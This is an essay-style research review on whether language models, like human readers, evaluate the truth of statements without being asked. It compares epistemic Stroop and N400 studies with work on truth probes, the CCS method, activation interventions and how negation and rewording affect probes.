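False sentences slowed both answers, as they would if their absurdity were distracting, but they slowed "yes" more than "no". This difference, about 100 milliseconds in one experiment and 180 in the other, is the epistemic Stroop effect. With faster presentation, students also answered "yes" more quickly than "no" after true sentences and more slowly than "no" after false ones, a reversal that general distraction wouldn't cause.

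Word association is a more serious rival explanation. Readers may be responding to the association between "mountains" and "high" rather than to the truth of the sentence. Pairs such as "Paris" and "France" cause the same problem in studies of language models. Richter and colleagues measured how closely the words in each sentence were associated in large collections of text. They found no systematic difference between true and false sentences, and differences in association did not account for the effect. This control is useful but crude, since two words can be closely associated whether or not one truly describes the other.

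The task also doesn't rule out that students briefly accepted a statement before rejecting it, since they took well over half a second to answer. Richter and colleagues conclude that Gilbert's model applies where people have little knowledge to draw on, and they don't claim to have refuted it. They also conclude that their experiments can't determine whether people check a statement during comprehension or after it.

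### The evaluative-mindset dispute

Students doing the spelling task still had to judge whether something was correct. Wiswede, Koranyi and colleagues (2013), in *Validating the truth of propositions*, argue that this may have put them in an evaluative mindset, which led them to evaluate the sentences too. They also point out that none of the sentences contained a negation. Every false sentence therefore combined words that didn't fit together, and the students may have reacted to the poor fit without working out whether the sentence was true.

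The N400 is an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word fits poorly with what came before. According to *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, Hagoort and colleagues found a larger N400 when people read the false claim that Dutch trains are white than the true claim that they are yellow. Readers seemed to detect the factual error as quickly as the nonsense in "Dutch trains are sour". But in an earlier study by Fischler and colleagues, "A robin is a truck" and "A robin is not a truck" produced equally large N400s, although only one is false. Negation therefore matters because a large N400 can reflect a mismatch between words even when the sentence is true.

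Wiswede and colleagues included a negation in half their sentences, which separated truth from fit. After each sentence, the word "true" or "false" appeared, and participants had to respond to that word. Other trials, mixed in with these, induced a mindset by having participants decide whether sentences were true in one condition and compare sentences in the other.

In the evaluative condition, people responded faster when the word matched the sentence's truth value, such as "false" after a false sentence. False sentences also produced a stronger negative brain signal between 0.5 and 1 second after the last word appeared. Neither effect occurred in the comparison condition, but the N400 to mismatched words occurred in both conditions. Wiswede and colleagues conclude that people process word meanings automatically but evaluate truth only when their task encourages it.

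If that is right, people don't evaluate truth by default when no one has asked them to. Someone who has to judge some of the sentences has a good reason to evaluate all of them, so the evaluative condition is close to asking people to evaluate every sentence.

Isberner and Richter (2014) used a similar task in *Does Validation During Language Comprehension Depend on an Evaluative Mindset?* but got a different result. Readers showed signs of checking even when nothing encouraged them to evaluate what they read, as long as the task required them to process its meaning. Richter and Rapp describe this condition less strictly in *Comprehension and Validation of Text Information*, saying that the effects were most prominent when readers processed meaning.

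Isberner and Richter showed the response word immediately after the sentence, whereas Wiswede and colleagues showed it after a delay, as Piest, Isberner and Richter (2018) note in *Don’t believe everything you hear*. A tendency to answer "no" might fade during the delay unless a person had some reason to hold on to it. This could explain the response times but not the brain recordings, which covered the first second after the last word and showed no late effect of truth in the comparison condition. A defender of routine validation would have to argue that the late signal reflects a decision about truth, and that people can detect a conflict with their knowledge without making that decision.

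Negation could explain more if people react only to how well the words fit. "Soft soap is not edible" would then push them towards "no" even though it is true. With negations in half the sentences, these reactions would cancel out, and any apparent effect of truth would disappear. The original epistemic Stroop effect would then be little evidence that readers check truth. Richter and Rapp summarise a study by Singer and Doering that points to differences between readers. Those who were poor at accessing their knowledge while reading had difficulty with false affirmative sentences and true negated ones, as they would if they were reacting to fit. Those who were good at it had difficulty with false sentences whether or not they contained a negation.

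People may also have read superficially in the comparison task, if they could compare two sentences largely by their wording. That would reconcile the null result with the condition that Isberner and Richter found. But the N400 shows that people at least related the meanings of the words to one another, so "processing meaning" would have to involve more than that, perhaps thinking about the situation the sentence describes.

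No single experiment varied timing, negation and depth of reading together, so the dispute remains partly unresolved. The evidence suggests that people can check whether a sentence is true without being asked to, but not that they check every sentence they read. Whether they check seems to depend partly on what they are doing with the sentence, even when the task has nothing to do with truth.

### Spoken sentences, pictures and children

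Piest and colleagues extended the task to speech. People saw a simple picture of, for example, a car and heard a sentence such as "This is a car" or "This is a bike". The word "correct" or "false" then appeared, and they pressed the key for that word. On a quarter of the trials, they also had to say what kind of object the picture showed, so they couldn't ignore the picture.

Sixty-nine university students did 120 trials in three blocks. In the first block, they responded about 20 milliseconds more slowly when the word they saw, "correct" or "false", conflicted with the truth of the sentence. This effect had disappeared by the third block. The effect was much larger in fourth-graders aged about ten. In their first block, they took 853 milliseconds to respond to "false" after a true sentence and 733 to respond to "correct". After a false sentence, they took 852 milliseconds to respond to "correct"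 and 777 to respond to "false". The effect shrank with practice but was still present in the third block. Piest and colleagues excluded 91 of the 283 children, mostly for making too many errors, so the size of the children's effect is less certain than its direction.

Piest and colleagues see the decline with practice as evidence that the effect is involuntary. Interference in the classic Stroop task also weakens as people learn to suppress it, and it is often larger in children, who are worse at suppressing responses. The larger effect in children also makes it less likely that validation is a habit skilled readers acquire late. But an evaluative mindset could also explain the decline. Instructions that mention "correct" and "false" could create one before the first trial, and people could drop it once they learn that evaluating doesn't help. The task also differs from reading about soap,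 because a listener has to look at the picture to know what "this" refers to.

### Reading to study and reading to understand

If validation is routine, it shouldn't depend much on why someone is reading. In *What you read vs. what you know*, van Moort (2022) asked people to read short texts either for general comprehension or to study them. Each target sentence contradicted background knowledge, the preceding text, both, or neither. People read at their own pace, one sentence at a time, and took a memory test the next day.

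Readers' goals changed how they read in general, but there was no clear evidence that the goals changed how they reacted to contradictions. Studying generally helped people remember the target sentences, except those that conflicted with the earlier text. Van Moort suggests that readers detect inconsistencies whatever their goal, and that the goal affects what they do next.

This fits with routine checking, but both groups were reading for meaning, so the study can't show what happens when people have a reason to ignore meaning, as they might when proofreading. Richter and Rapp cite work in which readers who deliberately looked for inaccuracies were less likely to pick up false information, so having that goal evidently protects readers more than routine checking alone.

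### Validation follows what readers believe

Readers can check a claim only as well as their knowledge allows. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, tested this with claims about disputed topics such as biofuels, cannabis and vegan diets for children. Their task also required less evaluation than a spelling test. 84 people read claims one word at a time and, after the last word, said whether that word was blue. They also answered occasional questions about the topic of a sentence, which gave them a reason to read for meaning.

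False claims slowed "yes" answers by 50 milliseconds, from 473 to 523, and "no" answers by about 37 milliseconds. The difference between the delays was not significant. The delays are therefore better evidence that something about false claims disrupted people than that false claims made them tend to answer "no".

The effect also depended on what people already believed. When a claim went against a person's position, a false one delayed "yes" by about 63 milliseconds compared with a true one. When it supported their position, the difference was about 8 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from zero. One of the false claims was that a vegan diet is healthy for children because the calcium in animal products harms them. The first sample gave only weak evidence that the effect depended on belief, but Abendroth and Richter replicated this result with 226 people while controlling for whether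 they knew the relevant facts. Readers who have the right knowledge may therefore not use it to check a claim they like.

Some statements in this research aren't clearly true or false. In a study by Gilead and colleagues, people judged the grammar of statements such as "The Internet has made people more isolated", and they were quicker to say "yes" when they agreed with the opinion. People who disagreed were slower, though they hadn't detected a falsehood. These experiments measure how well a sentence fits a reader's knowledge and beliefs, which psychologists often call plausibility. Plausibility comes in degrees, and a surprising truth may be less plausible than a well-made falsehood.

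Context can also change how well a statement fits. Wertgen and Richter wrote stories in which a character says that the Atlantic is the biggest ocean. Readers slowed down more when the character was an expert than when he or she had little expertise. The claim is equally false in both stories, but an expert is less likely to make such a mistake. Reading times therefore partly reflect how surprising it is for that character to make the claim.

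Noticing a problem does not always protect the reader either. Fazio and colleagues asked people general knowledge questions, and two weeks later had them read stories containing errors about the same facts. Some people then gave the stories' wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. This is hard to reconcile with Singer's claim that information must pass a check before readers use it to update their understanding. Either the check missed the errors, or people remembered them even though the check caught them.

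Errors that people don't report may also affect their reading times. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the question should name Noah. Williams, Cook and O'Brien put errors like this into stories and found that the errors disrupted reading even when readers didn't detect them. In the terms used for language models, this is evidence of some evaluation without a report.

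### Three controls for experiments on language models

The most direct approach to borrow is the unrelated task. A researcher could give a model "Soft soap is edible" and then ask whether the last word is spelled correctly. Instead of measuring response times, the researcher would compare the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" after true and false sentences. Some of the last words would need to be misspelled, to distinguish a tendency towards "no" from general disruption. If falsity creates a tendency towards "no", it should make "no" more likely whether or not the word is misspelled, whereas disruption should make the correct answer less likely in both cases.

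To address the mindset dispute, experiments on language models could vary what comes before the sentence. The prompt could open with examples that judge truth, examples that compare sentences, or no examples. The unrelated task should also vary in how much it depends on meaning, from counting letters to naming the topic. If truth had an effect only after truth-judging examples, the model would resemble the people tested by Wiswede and colleagues. If truth had an effect whenever the task required the model to use the sentence's meaning, the result would be closer to Isberner and Richter's.

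Finally, the researcher needs to find out which facts the model knows. Asking about each statement in a separate conversation, in several wordings, would separate statements like the one about soap from statements like the one about toothpaste. If the model checks statements against its knowledge, it should react differently to true and false ones only when it knows the relevant facts. A difference on facts it doesn't know would suggest that the wording gives the answer away, and testing negated versions would help show how. The most informative statements may be those the model consistently gets wrong. If it checks text against its stored information, its reactions to these statements should follow its mistaken answers, much as readers' reactions in the study by Abendroth and Richter partly followed their beliefs.

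## Why would a text predictor keep track of truth?

The first stage of training adjusts a language model to give more probability to the token that comes next in each document. If a document calls the moon landing a hoax, the model does better by predicting "hoax". Later training often rewards accurate answers, but that can't fully explain why truth probes work, because they also work on base models.

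Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a language model may predict text better if it tracks which statements are true. They compare it to an investor who cares only about profit but will probably make more money if she has accurate beliefs about companies. Some researchers, including Shanahan (2022), argue that a bare language model only works out which words are likely to follow which others, so nothing inside it can be sensitive to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a goal with the means of reaching it.

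Levinstein and Herrmann show that tracking truth could be useful to a language model, but they don't conclude that models must do it. They cite work on evolution in which organisms sometimes do better by misperceiving their situation, or by not forming beliefs about it at all. They consider it largely an empirical question whether predicting text favours accurate beliefs. Their argument also doesn't explain why knowing that one sentence is false would help a model predict the next.

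### A false statement as evidence about the writer

One possible reason is that writers differ in reliability. A false statement suggests that the writer is unreliable and so more likely to write something false next. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose 80% of writers are reliable and 95% of their statements are true, while the other 20% are unreliable and only half of their statements are true. A model reads one statement and predicts whether the same writer's next one will be true. If it ignores the truth of the first statement, its best estimate is

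0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86.

A model that registers whether the first statement is true can do better. Reliable writers produce false statements 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% of the time, counted over all statements, and unreliable writers produce them 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time. So the chance that a false statement came from a reliable writer is 0.04/0.14, or 0.286, and the chance that the next statement is true is

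0.286 × 0.95 + 0.714 × 0.5 = 0.63.

After a true statement, the chance that the writer is reliable is 0.76/0.86, or 0.884, so the chance that the next statement is true is 0.884 × 0.95 + 0.116 × 0.5 = 0.90.

Training measures error as loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The model that ignores truth has an expected loss of

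−0.86 ln 0.86 − 0.14 ln 0.14 = 0.405 nats per statement.

The same formula gives the model that tracks truth a loss of 0.660 after a false statement and 0.330 after a true one. False statements make up 14% of the total, so its average loss is 0.14 × 0.660 + 0.86 × 0.330 = 0.376. Tracking truth therefore lowers the loss by about 0.029 nats, or 7%. Around four-fifths of this reduction comes from cases where the first statement was false, because the model that ignores truth then assigns far too high a probability to the next one being true.

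The reduction in loss grows as the model processes more statements by the same writer. If the model could identify the kind of writer with certainty, its loss would fall to 0.297. But a website's name or the writer's spelling might reveal the kind of writer just as well, and if such cues were conclusive, the model would reach the same loss without evaluating any statements. The argument therefore applies best to text whose reliability isn't obvious from its style or source. It also assumes that the model has already learned the relevant facts, since otherwise it couldn't identify the first statement as false or work out what a true continuation would be.

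### Do models group writers by reliability?

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models learn to recognise groups of truthful and untruthful writers. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to questions that often attract false ones. On unrelated questions, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers cut it to 10%. The model seems to have learned which kind of writer to imitate, since the training answers contained no facts that would help with the test questions.

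Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on equations by four invented writers. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one version of the data, two writers were usually right about every operator and two were usually wrong. In the other, each writer was right about a different set of operators. Probes were better at predicting whether a model's answer would be true when the model had been trained on the first version, even for operators left out of the probes' training. Models seem to develop a general signal for truthfulness only when some writers are reliable across subjects.

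However, each equation began with a symbol for its writer, so the model could rely on what it had learned about the writer instead of checking the equation. The same is true in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a model on definitions marked with one of two random tags. One tag marked definitions that agreed with other training text, and the other marked definitions that contradicted it. In later training, the model absorbed new definitions more readily if they had the reliable tag. Training can evidently teach a model which sources are useful, but a model that can rely on a tag has less need to evaluate the text that follows it.

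Models can also identify a speaker from content alone. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave models about a hundred unremarkable biographical facts in the first person, such as the name of the speaker's dog. For the set describing Hitler, a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) named him about 90% of the time through most of its training. So a model could plausibly also infer a writer's reliability from a few statements.

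### How a small model learned to detect false statements

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied what happens when a model can't use labels or differences of style. They start from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

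They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were labelled certainly false, and two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that a bomb did not explode contains a "false" event but no false statement. So the result shows that reports of things not happening tend to appear together, which is weak evidence that false statements do too.

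For the main experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language. Each example contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and both are random otherwise. The first pair therefore shows whether the model should expect the second attribute to be correct.

Suppose there are *A* possible attributes, where *A* is very large. A model that knows whether the example is true has no loss on the last token of true examples. On false ones it can only guess, which costs ln *A*, so its average loss is (1 − ρ) ln *A*. A model without this information gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and each wrong one (1 − ρ)/*A*. It loses −ln ρ on true examples and ln *A* − ln(1 − ρ) on false ones. On average, knowing whether the example is true saves

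−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

The saving is largest, at 0.69 nats, when half the examples are true, and falls to 0.056 nats when 99% are true. This setting is more favourable than the one in the calculation about writers, because here a single statement almost always reveals whether the next will be true.

The simplest model in the study detects false statements by comparing them with what it has memorised. For both the subject and the attribute in the text, it adds the memorised match and subtracts the word itself, so "France" contributes "Paris" minus "France". When the text reads "France Paris", these terms largely cancel. "France Tokyo" leaves positive terms for "Paris" and "Japan" and negative terms for "France" and "Tokyo", so the false statement produces a longer vector. The model then rescales the vector to a fixed length, which shrinks its prediction for the second attribute more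 after a false statement than after a true one, making it less confident, as it should be. The rescaling also makes true and false examples linearly separable.

This resembles the matching process in the RI-Val model of human reading. But in this artificial language, a subject's "true" attribute is just the one that most often follows it in training.

When 99% of examples were true, a version of the model with all its parameters trainable learned in two stages. Within 1,000 training batches, it had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct second attribute even after a false statement. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, the model began to give the correct attribute less probability after false statements. When 99.9% of examples were true, the truth direction took longer to appear. When all of them were true, it never appeared, and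 the model learned to ignore the first statement.

This control is good evidence that a model can learn to track truth because doing so helps it predict text. But truth doesn't always have to be useful for a model to track it. In a simpler version, where the model had to attend equally to all earlier tokens, a truth direction appeared even without any false examples. A model might therefore evaluate some statements as a by-product of recalling facts.

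The experiments also suggest where to look for default evaluation. In one-layer models that learned where to attend, the truth signal was much stronger at the second subject than at the end of the first statement. In four of five training runs with three layers, the model computed the signal at the end of the first statement and then copied it forward. Both count as default evaluation because nobody asked for a verdict, but a probe at the statement positions could miss the kind found in the one-layer models.

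### What happens in larger models?

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained small but more conventional models on ordinary sentences, such as statements about where people work. They paired true sentences with true ones and false ones with false ones, and found the same two stages. Each model learned only one kind of fact, so these experiments don't show how a single truth direction could cover many subjects.

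They then tested Llama 3 8B on sentences about the languages people speak. The model gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Because the model only had to continue the text, this is better evidence that it evaluates truth by default than a true-or-false question would provide. But the false sentences were also improbable, and a model might learn only that one improbable sentence tends to follow another.

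Copies of the open model Pythia-6.9B saved during its training on ordinary text show how these effects develop. The model completes a factual statement after a context that is either entirely true or entirely false. The uncertainty gap in the table is how much more uncertain the model is about the next token after a false context than after a true one. The probe predicts whether the context was true.

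| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Uncertainty gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

The stages overlap here, with the truth signal strengthening while the model is still memorising facts, perhaps because it keeps encountering new ones. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that rescaling creates the signal in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. The results from the larger model support the prediction that truth information emerges alongside factual knowledge, but not the mechanism found in the toy model.

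### Frequency, plausibility and the speaker's view

A model might predict text well enough by learning which claims are common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. Models with 86 million parameters gave it 59% when the errors were random and 49% when the errors followed one consistent false rule. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. With one false rule of a different design, the models slightly favored the correct solutions, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

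These results are compatible with the argument about writers, because the training data contained no reliable writers for the models to identify. But they show that prediction rewards what is regular and common, whether or not it is true. If most writers repeat a misconception, a model could treat it like a fact.

Plausibility and truth may also compete throughout training. Wen and colleagues showed partly trained models examples of obviously true and false claims, then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training went on, the models switched back and forth between judging by what is true and by what sounds true. The models were asked for verdicts, so the results don't show which one a model tracks when it is only reading. In two base models, Laubrock found that a direction learned from plain sentences tracked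 whether a city and country belong together, whether or not the sentence was negated.

Fiction, error and role-play create a different difficulty, because a model must predict what a character would say, which may be false. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a scripted conversation in which a chatbot makes mystical claims about chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Afterwards, the model represented false answers about the conversation's topic as more factual than true ones. For basic science, it mostly still represented true answers as more factual. In a scripted argument over whether language models are conscious, the representations flipped back and forth as the model took each side.

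An openly fictional story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, perhaps because the model had only told a story, whereas in the other conversations it appeared to have made the claims itself. Lampinen and colleagues measured activations after a question and its answer, so the question may have influenced the result.

A model can imitate an unreliable speaker while still keeping track of the truth. In the equation experiments by Joshi and colleagues, probes could recover both the true and the false answer before the model produced either, whichever kind of writer it was imitating.

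### When should default evaluation occur?

If models track truth because it reveals a writer's reliability, they should evaluate statements mainly when they know the relevant facts and the source's reliability is unclear. A trustworthy label on the source should make evaluation less useful. The effects should also spread across subjects, so after "The city of Paris is in Australia", a model should become less confident that the same writer will get a chemistry fact right. The Llama test didn't cover this because all its sentences were about languages.

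If tracking how often claims appear in text is enough for prediction, the model should react to unusual claims whether they are true or false. It should fail to detect common misconceptions and have trouble with negations and unfamiliar sums. It would have a signal that often matches truth, but it would not evaluate truth by default.

If the model mainly tracks what a speaker would say, its reaction should depend on who is speaking. It should react strongly to the claim that Paris is in Australia when the claim appears in a geography textbook, and weakly when it comes from a character known for getting everything wrong. Human readers similarly slow down more for an expert's mistake than for a novice's.

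If Levinstein and Herrmann are right, a model should evaluate truth more when accuracy matters more for the text that follows. For example, it should be more likely to check a claim about a bridge's load limit if it is about to predict an engineer's calculations than if it is about to predict a list of unrelated claims. They suggest asking a model to think hard about a sentence before probing it, which might make truth easier to detect. But a signal that appeared only after that instruction would be evidence that the model evaluates truth when asked.

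## Can truth be read from a model that is only reading?

If a model evaluates statements by default, it should do so even when the prompt contains only a statement. The best-known early method for reading truth from activations didn't test this, because its prompts contained questions.

### Early probes, with and without a question

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a way to extract answers from a model's activations without telling the probe which answers are correct. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be right. For each question they wrote two texts, one ending in each answer, and recorded the activations at the last token. They then subtracted the average for all texts with the same ending, so that the probe couldn't just detect the final word.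 The probe gives the two texts probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ of being true, and training makes this sum as small as possible:

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)².

The first term pushes the probabilities to add up to one. The second pushes one of the probabilities towards zero, since the probe could otherwise satisfy the first term by outputting 0.5 every time.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS got 71.2% of answers right. The models' own answers, corrected for a preference for one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. CCS was also less affected by misleading prompts. When the prompt opened with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

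But these prompts did request an answer. In one, the question is whether the sentiment of "I loved this movie" is positive or negative, followed by the answer "positive", and the probe uses the activations at that last word. By then the model has processed the question, so the result concerns evaluation on request. In two of the models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, every token can also attend to the whole text, so the question could have affected those activations even if it had come at the end.

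Another weakness of CCS is that nothing in its formula refers to truth. Any property that one text in each pair has and the other lacks would satisfy it equally well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) constructed cases where unsupervised methods like CCS picked up a prominent feature other than knowledge. They expect future methods of this kind to have trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it simulates knows.

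Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used statements labeled true or false but did not ask the model to judge them. Levinstein and Herrmann describe the dataset as 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". Azaria and Mitchell ran these through OPT-6.7b, a Meta model, and trained a small neural network, or probe, on the activations for five subjects before testing it on the sixth. The probe could therefore succeed only by finding something that true statements about animals share with true statements about, say, inventions. When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, accuracy ranged from 69% to 88%, depending on the subject and the layer.

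### Marks and Tegmark's intervention

Marks and Tegmark wrote simpler statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and tested them on three sizes of LLaMA-2. To find where these models might store a statement's truth, they used a prompt with two labelled statements followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, then copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and one layer at a time. The model became more likely to answer "TRUE" when the copied activations came from the city's name, the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), or the end of the prompt, just before the answer.

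The activations at the end of the statement are the most interesting because they come after the whole claim but before the words "This statement is:". Marks and Tegmark then removed the labelled examples and recorded activations at the same point for bare statements. In the two larger models, true and false statements about one subject formed separate clusters along the directions in which the activations varied most, which were found without labels. Probes trained on sentences like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, although the two sets share almost no vocabulary. In the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, the number sentences instead clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty".

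To test whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark changed the activations. Their prompt gave two Spanish translations, each followed by "This statement is:" and the correct verdict, then a third translation followed by the same words but no verdict. At the end of the third statement, they added a direction if the statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true. They had learned the direction from statements without this prompt and scaled it to match the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. They scored the effect from 0, for no change in the verdict, to 1, where the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or called true statements false as confidently as it did false ones. The results below are for directions they found by subtracting the mean activation for false statements from the mean for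 true statements.

| Source of the direction | 13B, false made true | 13B, true made false | 70B, false made true | 70B, true made false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Number comparisons, "larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely non-factual text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the first row, a direction that Marks and Tegmark found while the model was only reading about cities nearly reversed the model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary. So whatever the model computes about a bare statement is in a form it can use to answer a request. Whether the model uses it without a request remains open.

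The direction in the last row came from text that makes no factual claims, where the final token was either the most likely one or the hundredth most likely. It was a poor guide to truth across the datasets as a whole, yet adding it made the models accept false statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because true Spanish translations are much more probable than false ones (truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95), but they leave the question open. Repeating the intervention on negated translations would help test this explanation, because the correlation there is −0.89.

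A probe's accuracy was also a poor guide to its influence. Logistic regression on the same city data produced a probe that classified the Spanish statements about as well, but in the 13-billion-parameter model its direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52.

### Why the word "not" misleads a probe

Most of the probes that Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt did worse than chance on negated statements. They retrained the probes with negated statements about companies and with the affirmative versions of the scientific facts in the test, but this raised accuracy on negated scientific facts only to between 53% and 60%.

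Four sentences illustrate the problem. A model might represent two properties of each: whether the sentence is true and whether the city and country belong together.

| Statement | True? | Do the city and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | No | No |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | No | Yes |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Yes | No |

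In the first two sentences, the properties always agree, so a probe trained on such sentences can't tell them apart. Suppose the model adds a vector *g* for true sentences and subtracts it for false ones, and does the same with a perpendicular vector *m* for matching and mismatched pairs. The activations are then *g* + *m* for "in France" and −*g* − *m* for "in Australia", and the probe learns the direction *g* + *m*. For "not in Australia", the activation is *g* − *m*, and the probe's score is

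(*g* + *m*)·(*g* − *m*) = |*g*|² − |*m*|².

If *m* is longer than *g*, this is negative, so the probe classifies a true sentence as false and "not in France" as true. If the two vectors are equally long, the probe can't separate the negated sentences. The direction *g* alone would classify all four correctly, but a researcher needs sentences of both kinds to find it.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) identified this structure in real models. It reported a general truth direction, corresponding to *g*, and a second direction, corresponding to *m*, whose relation to truth depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. According to a summary of the paper, the pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, including a base model. A classifier trained to separate the two directions was 94% accurate on simple statements. The summary's author concedes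 in a reply to a reader that the general direction might combine simpler features, which may not vary together in other kinds of text.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the problem in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones. The best directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. In the notation above, the cosine is (|*g*|² − |*m*|²)/(|*g*|² + |*m*|²), which makes *m* about one and a half times as long as *g*, so the calculation predicts a near-total reversal. Poulis and colleagues found that the balance also shifts within a model, where *m* dominates in early layers and *g* dominates by the middle ones.

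Vicidomini mixed both kinds of sentence and looked for the most prominent difference within pairs, without labelling polarity. The result was almost exactly *m* (a cosine of 0.959). *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), which reworks CCS, found truth as the leading direction in Llama-2, followed by whether the city and country match and then by polarity itself. The most prominent property seems to vary between models and methods. This is a practical reason for Farquhar and colleagues' worry, since a method without labels could pick out either property.

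Researchers disagree about whether the failures come from the probes or the models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six subjects in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They conclude that weaker models represent truth inconsistently. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, both trained and tested probes on negated statements. Negation did not worsen the probes' performance in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so they attribute the earlier failures to the probes.

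Both can be right, because the activations can encode whether negated sentences are true even when a probe trained on affirmative ones uses the wrong direction. The better models in Bao and colleagues' comparison may also have a longer *g* relative to *m*.

This matters for default evaluation because *m* alone could be just a familiar association. To represent "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as true, a model has to combine the mismatch between Paris and Australia with the word "not", which together make the sentence true. Models evidently do this for simple sentences without being asked.

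### Could the probe be detecting typical wording?

Probes may still be responding to how typical a text is rather than to whether it is true. Negated sentences provide one control, because a probe that relied only on probability would fail on either the affirmative or the negated Spanish translations.

Compound sentences are a less familiar control for separating truth from typical wording. If two claims are joined with "and", one false claim makes the whole sentence false and less typical, but if they are joined with "or", the sentence can still be true. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on both kinds of compound in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes beat chance on both, but did notably worse with "or" on three subjects (animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words). One would expect this if the probes were partly detecting typical wording, although the model may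 also interpret "or" less reliably.

Two other controls test for simpler artefacts. Bao and colleagues replaced the trained parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and fitted four kinds of probe to statements about animals. The AUROCs fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the words alone could not explain the probes' success. Vicidomini controlled for differences in the last word, such as between "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", by ending every sentence with a full stop and measuring the activations there. Without the full stop, the average AUROC across six models was already 0.534 at the input, before the first layer. With it, the average was 0.5, which is chance level.

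The most serious challenge comes from rewording. Haller and colleagues altered statements in ways meant to preserve their meaning: they added typing errors and stray punctuation, used Yoda's word order, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered set, so a lower score would reflect the model's activations rather than a probe's failure to handle new wording. On the original simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached an AUROC of at least 0.96. With the errors and the odd word order, the AUROC fell in proportion to how improbable the altered text was under the model. It fell similarly on questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. Probes on the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, declined faster than those on most smaller models.

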